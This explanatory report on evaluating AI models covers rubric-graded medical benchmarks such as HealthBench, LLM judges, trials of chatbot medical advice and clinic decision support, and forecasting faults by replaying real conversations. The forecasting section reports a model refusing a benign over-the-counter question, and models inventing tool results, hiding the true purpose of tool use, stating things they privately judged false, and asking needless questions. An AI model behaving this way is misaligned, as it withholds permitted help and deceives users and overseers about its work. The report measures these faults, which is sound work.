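Even a prompt in a real user's exact words may not show how a chat product performs if it is sent through a programming interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their public chat pages and through the programming interfaces that evaluators normally use. Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the programming interfaces, and copying the chat products'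 known instructions and settings didn't reliably close the gap. An evaluator who wants to measure a chat product's performance therefore needs to send requests like those of its users to the product itself.

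## Medical answers graded by physicians' criteria

The graders described so far could mostly compare a result with a correct one, such as a refund of $54.04 or a test that passes. A parent's question to a chatbot about a child's fever has no single correct reply. A reply may be accurate but leave out the signs of an emergency, or cover everything but be too long to take in. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025, can give such replies partial credit. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for what an answer should and shouldn't contain.

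The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries and that the conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages. The physicians' lists contain 48,562 different criteria. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI generated some of the conversations synthetically, obtained others from people trying to provoke bad answers, and selected conversations for difficulty. The conversations resemble real ones but aren't a random sample of them.

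### Turning criteria into a score

Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something undesirable. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, give the scoring rule:

score = points for the criteria the answer meets, penalties included ÷ total positive points available

Suppose the physicians wrote four criteria for the question about the fever:

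- **+8:** lists the signs that mean the child needs emergency care
- **+5:** asks how old the child is
- **+3:** advises giving the child plenty to drink
- **−6:** recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children

The positive points add up to 16. An answer that lists the warning signs, advises plenty to drink and recommends aspirin meets the first, third and fourth criteria, so it scores

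(8 + 3 − 6) ÷ 16 = 5 ÷ 16 = 0.31.

This number means the answer earned 31% of the available points after penalties. It is not the probability that the answer is right, or the share of its statements that are true. An answer that only asks how old the child is also scores 5 ÷ 16, even though it is merely unhelpful and the first answer could harm the child.

Which of the two answers ranks higher depends on the weights. If the physicians had set the penalty for aspirin at 10 points, the first answer would score 0.06 and rank below the second, but with a 2-point penalty it would score 0.56 and rank above it. Each desirable item the physicians add to the list also reduces the effect of the aspirin penalty. A 6-point penalty lowers the score by 0.38 when 16 positive points are available, but by only 0.10 when there are 60.

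A single conversation can score below zero. Even an empty reply can, because some penalties are for omissions. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) graded 20 models on the benchmark's 610 conversations about mental health. When Claude Opus 5 refused to answer someone who wanted an over-the-counter remedy for anxiety, its empty reply scored −0.34.

HealthBench's overall score is the average of its conversation scores, with negative averages set to zero, so weak models with different negative averages get the same score. In a chart published by OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations.

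Average scores also depend on which qualities the physicians chose to write criteria for. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the benchmark, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of the user's situation, 8% clear communication and 4% following instructions. A model therefore gains much more by answering more completely than by writing more clearly.

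Physicians who answered the conversations without AI scored 0.13, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. The Decoder points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. A physician who writes two sentences of sound advice will miss most of a long list of criteria, so the gap is weak evidence about medical skill. Physicians who could use OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, almost the same as the 0.49 those models scored alone.

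### Criteria that are wrong or out of place

Physicians make mistakes when writing criteria. Hisada and colleagues had Japanese physicians adapt 79 of the conversations, and more than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original lists. One list deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another gave 7 points for telling the patient to stop a medicine and also deducted 10 for it, so a model that gave this advice lost 3 points whether or not the advice was right. Several physicians had contributed criteria to that list, and nobody had reconciled them.

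Other criteria are right in one country and wrong in another. In a conversation about acute chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, one criterion gives 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues had the conversations translated into Japanese and collected 54 answers to this one from 18 models. None of the answers met the criterion, since a person in Japan has to call 119. After the physicians changed the number in the criterion, 48 of the 54 answers met it. The score of one answer from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84 once the whole list of criteria was adapted to Japan.

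The average over all 79 conversations rose by only 0.027, and the models' ranking changed little. So a translated benchmark could still have identified the better models, but it would have been a poor guide to which advice a Japanese hospital needed to fix.

### How the judge decides

A full HealthBench test needs tens of thousands of verdicts, too many for physicians to give each time a company tests a model, so a language-model judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether each criterion is met. Flathers and colleagues reproduce its instructions. The judge receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns a short explanation followed by "true" or "false". A separate program adds up the points.

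The instructions cover several cases where judges might otherwise differ. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them. But if the criterion introduces examples with words like "such as", the answer doesn't need to include every one. For instance, if a criterion requires a warning that iron tablets can cause side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", a warning about cramps meets it, even though cramps aren't listed. For penalties, the judge decides whether the answer does what the criterion penalizes, not whether the answer is good, so the right verdict on an answer that avoids the penalized behavior is "false".

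To check the judge, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same answers. Simple accuracy can mislead here. If answers meet 80% of the criteria, a judge that always returns "true" is right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore use a measure called macro F1, which *LiveMedBench* (2026) defines as the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. For "true", the formula is

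F1 = 2 × correct "true" verdicts ÷ (2 × correct "true" verdicts + wrong "true" verdicts + wrong "false" verdicts),

and the formula for "false" swaps the two words. The judge that always returns "true" gets 0.89 on the first score and 0 on the second, so its macro F1 is 0.44.

As a judge, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the agreement between physicians. If the two verdicts were equally common and the errors evenly split, this score would mean that the judge disagreed with the physicians on about 29% of criteria. Physicians also often disagree with one another. In Japan, pairs of physicians who independently graded the same answers agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with an F1 of 0.756.

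Hisada and colleagues then settled the disagreements to produce final verdicts, and tested nine judge configurations against them. All nine agreed with the final verdicts more often than two physicians had agreed with each other (0.756), and the best reached 0.851. This doesn't show that the judges are better than physicians, because physicians also agreed with the final verdicts more often than with each other. When two physicians disagree about a yes-or-no question, the final verdict has to match one of them, so the average physician agreed with the final verdicts on 75.6% of criteria plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or about 88%. That figure favours the physicians, because the final verdicts were based on their own. The fairest reading is that the best judge was about as reliable as a single physician.

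The best judge was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with its reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on made the judges slightly worse. GPT-6.1 Sol came last at 0.795, so a model that answers medical questions well is not necessarily the best at grading other models' answers.

### Different verdicts on the same answer

A judge's verdicts also vary between runs. Hisada and colleagues measured this with 183 criteria that were worded identically in the translated and adapted lists. The judge graded the same answers against each criterion twice and changed its verdict 7.3% of the time.

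*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a similar test in which a judge chooses the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 50 pairs ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The same model still won overall in every run. As with the rerun noise in coding tests, the disagreement comes from close cases, and much of it cancels out in a large average.

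Switching to a different judge usually changes verdicts more than rerunning the same one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at temperature 1, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. In October 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores* reported tests that varied only the judge and kept the models' answers fixed, in which the overall result could stay almost the same even though many individual verdicts changed.

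Some judges are also stricter than others. Flathers and colleagues had three judges grade the same stored answers from every model. These are five of the results:

| Model graded | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judge: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.695 | 0.586 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.592 | 0.462 | 0.483 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.538 | 0.413 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.538 | 0.393 | 0.407 |
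| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.516 | 0.401 | 0.405 |

Gemini scored all the models, including itself, more leniently than the other judges did. It gave its own answers 0.538, about 0.12 more than the other judges gave them. It gave Qwen3-8B the same score, which exceeded the other judges' scores by even more. When Flathers and colleagues corrected for each judge's overall strictness, all three judges' preferences for their own answers became too small to distinguish from zero, with Gemini's falling to 0.006. The three judges also ranked the 20 models almost identically. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, but each judge's ranking is fairly trustworthy.

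Judge errors matter most when real failures are rare. HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version of the benchmark, reports error rates on 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. OpenAI's o1 had an error rate of 8% in the original paper and 20% in Inspect Evals, which used a sample of 250 conversations and a different judge, GPT-4o-mini. If the true rate was 8%, a judge that caught every real error and wrongly failed 13% of good answers would report 20%, and more than half of the reported errors would be the judge's own. That share will grow as models improve unless judges improve too.

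### Longer answers earn more

A longer answer has more chances to meet criteria, so HealthBench tends to reward length even when the judge makes no mistakes. HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark, corrects for this. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, so every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 lower the score by about 0.03. For HealthBench Hard, c is 0.0000784 and the reduction is about 0.08.

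Correcting for answer length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. After the correction, KMed-31B scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41. Working backwards through the formula gives uncorrected scores of about 42 and 39, so KMed-31B's lead came from its longer answers.

Adjusting for length can also shrink an apparent improvement. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) gave extra medical training to Apertus-70B, a fully open model. Its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. With the length adjustment, the gain was less than half as large (35.7% to 40.3%). The adjustment is crude, however, because it penalizes a sentence about warning signs as much as a sentence of padding.

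Length bias in the judge is a separate problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for it by comparing answers with padded and shortened versions. It found that most of its five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five recognised when the longer answer was more complete. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, and it warns against assuming that the same holds for other tasks. Evaluators therefore have to test their chosen judge on the task at hand.

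### Making a judge more reliable

One remedy is to calibrate the judge, which means measuring its errors on answers that people have already graded and correcting for them. If a judge accepts a share a of the answers that people accept and a share b of those that people reject, then

true rate = (judge's rate − b) ÷ (a − b).

The faulty refund grader in the first section rejected 10% of correct refunds and accepted 20% of failed ones, so a is 0.9 and b is 0.2. It reported a success rate of 82.0%. The formula gives (0.820 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7, or about 88.6%, close to the true rate of 88.5%. This corrects the average but not individual verdicts. It also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on new answers as on the ones people graded, which may not hold when a new model writes in a different style.

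Repeated judging averages out random error, and using several judges can also average out their individual biases. Scale AI, a company that builds and evaluates AI agents, found that results from the same test could change by 10% to 15% from one day to the next. Its engineers gave three judges differently worded versions of the same instructions and combined the verdicts, which cut the variance by at least half. If the judges' errors were unrelated, using three would cut it by two thirds.

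Adding judges can't remove errors that they share. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is right only 80% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the errors of three language-model judges with those of Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for the permitted verdicts, on answers that people had graded. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected judges with such different designs to make different mistakes.

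On the HealthBench criteria in this study, the language-model judges agreed with the physicians' majority on 70% to 80% of verdicts, and Jev agreed on 77%. Where all the judges contradict the human label, the label itself may sometimes be wrong. An evaluator can check by asking another physician to review those criteria.

Narrower criteria help as well. If a criterion requires an answer to name the warning signs and give the emergency number, an answer that does only one of these earns no points. The Japanese physicians split some such criteria. They also removed duplicate criteria, which had effectively doubled the weight of the same requirement.

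Grading one criterion at a time is meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one point improves the verdict on another. It makes the test more expensive, and the benefit may be small, since Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions when the judges read a whole list at once. Judges who grade only on narrow criteria also can't penalize a mistake that nobody anticipated. If the list for the fever question doesn't mention aspirin, the answer that recommends it loses no points for doing so.

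### The worst of several answers

HealthBench also includes a measure called worst-at-k, the average score of the worst of k answers to the same conversation. It is similar to pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, but applies to graded scores instead of pass/fail results. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) describes how to estimate it on another medical test, in which a model answers each of 60 cases ten times. The evaluators draw k of the ten scores, keep the lowest, and average the results over the cases.

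Suppose four answers to one question score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, for an average of 0.6. The six possible pairs of answers have lower scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The average of these lower scores, the worst-at-2, is 0.47. The worst-at-4 is 0.3. If every score were 0 or 1, worst-at-k would equal pass^k.

The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that worst-case performance was a third lower than average. A model averaging 0.60, for example, would fall to 0.40. Models were still unreliable in emergencies and in conversations where they should have asked for more information.

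Judge error can cause part of such a fall. If a judge grades ten equally good answers with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score will on average be about 0.08 below the mean. Evaluators who report worst-at-k should therefore grade each answer several times, or have a person check the lowest-scoring ones.

### Choosing between two answers

A grader can choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each against a list of criteria. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues automated this method for medical questions. Clinicians had compared two models' answers on difficult cases without knowing which model wrote which, and the researchers kept the 576 pairs on which the clinicians were unanimous. The best single automated judge agreed with the clinicians with a kappa of 0.583, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without ties, kappa was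 0.715. Keeping only unanimous pairs made the judge's task easier.

A judge comparing two answers may favour the one shown first. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge's choice changed. Repeating each comparison in a single order wouldn't have removed this bias.

A grader comparing two answers can take everything into account, including faults that no list mentions. A physician could immediately prefer the reply that asks the child's age to the one that recommends aspirin, even though both score 0.31. But the verdict doesn't show whether the better answer is good enough, since both could be dangerous. It also doesn't show how much better that answer is, because a model with a small but consistent advantage can win almost every comparison. After medical training, Apertus-70B won 89.7% of comparisons with its earlier version, although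 its length-adjusted HealthBench score was only 4.6 points higher.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. The same trained model won only 35.8% of comparisons with MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. HealthBench puts the models on one scale, with adjusted scores of 35.7% for the original Apertus, 40.3% for the trained model and 48.1% for MedGemma.

Pass/fail grading most directly measures how often a model makes a particular error, such as missing an emergency. It works well when one fault should outweigh everything else. Under a rule against recommending aspirin to a child, the first fever answer would fail no matter how many points it earned elsewhere. However, a nearly complete answer and a useless one get the same grade if both miss the threshold. A company could combine the methods by requiring every answer to pass a few safety checks, scoring the other criteria by points,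 and having physicians compare a sample of answers directly.

### HealthBench Professional and scores in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations between physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians. The tasks are consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each list of criteria over three phases, according to the abstract in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*. This process should reduce contradictions like the one about stopping a medicine. But OpenAI selected the examples partly because its own current models found them difficult. Scores will therefore be lower than in everyday use, and comparisons with other companies' models may be biased against OpenAI.

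The table shows leading results from several versions. The rows use different conversations and judges, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Test | Scores |
|---|---|
| HealthBench, 2025 | o3 0.60; GPT-4o 0.32 |
| Mental-health conversations, August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 0.63; GPT-5.5 0.62; Claude Opus 5 0.62 |
| Japanese adaptation, November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.63; Claude Opus 5.5 0.61; GPT-6.1 Sol 0.57 |
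| HealthBench Professional, length-adjusted, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol 0.59; Claude Opus 5 0.58 |

In the mental-health conversations, the top five models were statistically tied. Three newer models scored lower than their companies' earlier ones: Claude Fable 5 was below Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 below Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below GPT-5.5. Flathers and colleagues conclude that general progress doesn't automatically improve conversations about mental health. The newer models might also have scored lower because they write answers that the 2025 criteria don't reward. Even a perfect answer would rarely score 1.0, because some criteria are faulty and the judge misses some points an answer has earned.

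In September 2026 OpenAI added a separate mental health benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts in the field (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Most earlier mental health tests had focused on emergencies.

For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 replies from physicians and models, and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians' on every quality it assessed. This is better evidence than the 0.13 from 2025, because the panel judged the replies as a whole rather than against a list of points. The comparison still doesn't measure whether such answers help the people who ask for them, only the quality of the text.

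## Medical advice from chatbots in the hands of real users

A chatbot's advice can help only a user who gives it the relevant facts and picks out the part of the reply that matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how often that happens in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). When the researchers gave three models a full description of a patient, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models about the same patients named one about a third of the time.

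### Ten patients and four ways to get advice

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, covering problems from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions a patient should consider. Each scenario included unnecessary details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to decide what mattered.

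Participants imagined that they had the symptoms at home. Three groups each consulted one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used their usual sources, which for most were a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group, and also gave each model the full scenarios 600 times without a participant.

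| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' final answers included a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time.

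Chatbot users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Random guessing would give 20%. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Without users, the models averaged only 56.3% on scenarios that the doctors considered unambiguous, so the models' own errors probably caused some of the bad decisions about care.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. It did not penalise wrong guesses, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller on the question about care, which allowed only one answer.

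### Where the right answer got lost

On average, a relevant condition came up in 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full text. Participants who saw a relevant condition then often failed to name one in their final answer. Even if every correct answer came from the conversation, only about half of them did.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

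Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a participant who reported an hour of severe stomach pains. The model suggested indigestion. The participant hadn't mentioned where the pain was or how often it came, details that would have pointed to gallstones.

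The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In another, a model gave the participant part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number to call.

Two people given the brain-bleed scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort from light. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and consider a painkiller, and the other to go to the emergency room. The second person had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the "worst headache ever", the classic description of this kind of bleed.

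The two messages didn't contain the same facts, although Bean and colleagues treat the replies to them as inconsistent. A doctor who received the first message would probably have asked how the headache began.

Some participants limited what the model could tell them by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two seemed to trust the model because it sounded confident or human, and one held back information to test it. Others noticed a mistake and steered the conversation back on course.

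### Exams and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether developers could have predicted such failures from two tests that don't require recruiting 1,298 people. The first used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. Exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

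For the second test, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Like the simulated shop customers, they did better than people. They also behaved much more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

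The simulations also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated GPT-4o users scored 10 points higher at choosing care, real users scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores showed no relationship, though a weak one could exist because estimates from ten scenarios per model have wide margins of error. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected users to name a relevant condition nearly twice as often as they did.

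The trial didn't test rubric grading. Graders using a rubric can give a model credit for asking how a headache began, but they can't measure whether the person would answer or would then go to hospital.

### Old models, acted symptoms and a search engine

The models in the trial date from 2024, and OpenAI has since phased out the one it supplied. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by The Star said current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Such questions address one cause of failure, missing information, since the old models usually named a relevant condition once they had all the facts. They would help less with the second problem, where participants saw a relevant condition but didn't name it.

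Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI in medicine at Stanford, objects that people may ask about their own health differently than about an invented case. This could bias the results in either direction. Real patients might do better because they can say where it hurts without consulting a text, and they have more reason to persist than a participant paid £2.25. But they may also be frightened, and they don't have a summary written by doctors in front of them.

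The control group could search the web, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help at all. It does compare chatbots with what people with symptoms can already use, which is the more practical question. The difference between how the models performed alone and how they performed with users doesn't depend on the control group.

A larger trial in China used newer models. According to the registry entry on Syfrah (2025), 6,360 people each read one of 48 scenarios and gave a diagnosis and a level of care. They answered first unaided, then again after using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. Comparing the two answers separates what the tool contributed from what people already knew. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry includes no results.

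Some 2026 studies test newer models without human users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* compared test formats on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models chose the right level of care in 63.6% of cases under a constrained format and 70.1% under a more natural one. One of the structured prompts told the model to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. An unrealistic test can therefore also make a model look worse than it is.

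*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests should begin before the patient's problem has become a clear question. Doctors turn the problem into a clear question by taking a history. In an older study the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients. The paper tests whether models ask key questions first and correct unsafe plans.

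Even trials with human participants usually measure only what people intend to do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that experiments on trust in chatbots' medical advice relied largely on stated intentions. To find out what happens to patients, researchers have to follow them after real consultations.

### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

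Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' work during visits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Njeri, a clinical officer, says the tool helped her detect an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of Penda's patients.

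AI Consult runs inside the electronic medical record. When the clinician finishes a section, GPT-4o reviews the notes so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits and marked clinically meaningful errors. The table gives the results for the main period, from March, with the first month's reductions for comparison. The error rates are approximations calculated from the published reductions.

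| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

### Alerts that nobody acted on

During the first month, clinicians had training but no further encouragement. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate the same figure for them. At the start, it was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the warnings were hardly changing what clinicians did.

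Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had become slow because many people were using it at once, a problem that hadn't appeared in testing before the launch. Engineers rewrote the software so that replies took less than three seconds on average. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine, when it was too late to change the prescription.

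From March, Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and told clinicians how their figures compared with others'. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

Grading GPT-4o's advice would not have revealed the slow replies or the ignored warnings. The effect of the coaching itself is less certain, because Penda also improved the tool's instructions during the first month and the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

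The physicians judged only what clinicians wrote down, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. The physicians agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. GPT-4.1's grades of the notes showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' grades. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

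### Better decisions, similar recoveries

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Among those who had seen a clinician with the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

Patients' behavior after a visit is also an unreliable measure of good care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help outside Penda afterward (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed.

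*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, which also used GPT-4o and followed 9,691 Penda patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

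Reviewers again found that clinicians with the tool wrote notes with better diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts considered 92% of 1,000 red warnings at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and partly followed another 57.3%. This time, clinicians had no added incentives to use the tool.

About 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the tool, which left little room for improvement. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. Allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician would raise that number. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, could take more than 100,000 patients. Few developers could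 run a trial of that size for every new model, so cheaper forecasts, such as those from replaying recorded conversations, are attractive.

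## Forecasting a new model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

A company about to replace a chatbot model can use people's conversations with the old model as a large sample of what they ask. In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to use these conversations, called Deployment Simulation. The new model answers a message from each of many recorded conversations, and a grader counts how often the answers contain a particular fault. This rate is the forecast for how often the fault will occur after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares such forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5 series with the models' behaviour after release.

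### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Engineers draw user messages from recent conversations with the current model, giving every message the same chance.
2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest.
3. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in software as close as possible to the real product's.
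4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of fault. The engineers add any they find to their list, and a language-model judge with fixed instructions then measures the rate of each fault.
5. After release, the same judge grades the new model's real conversations, and the engineers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for hotels in Lisbon, received three suggestions, and then asked what four nights would cost with tax. The replay keeps both questions and the old model's suggestions, and the new model answers the second question. It may use its browser tool to do the multiplication while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking, and the judge would record one case of it.

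In the formula for expected quality, D now comes from actual use, p belongs to the new model, and g is 1 if the reply contains the fault and 0 if it doesn't. The average is then a fault rate.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the analysis.

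The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main results therefore don't cover uses such as a hospital building GPT-5.4 into its own software or a student uploading an essay.

The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as hate, help with crimes, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Eight are forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results or asking needless questions instead of doing the task. The last is reasoning that mentions being in a test. All are rare. The most common, presenting information as true after privately reasoning that it isn't, occurred in about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies.

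### More common or less common

Before a release, a developer wants to know which faults will become more common. OpenAI already tested for this with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The tests covered nine kinds of harmful content, so three model changes gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27, the replays were right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

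Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. No model produced any in response to those prompts, so each test ended in a tie, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the replays were right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. The replays were right in all four cases and Challenging Prompts in two. That favours the replays, but four cases are too few to show by how much.

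The replays' only wrong forecast was for sexual content in GPT-5.2. Both the replays and the hard prompts indicated that the rate would fall, but the actual rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

### How far off the rates were

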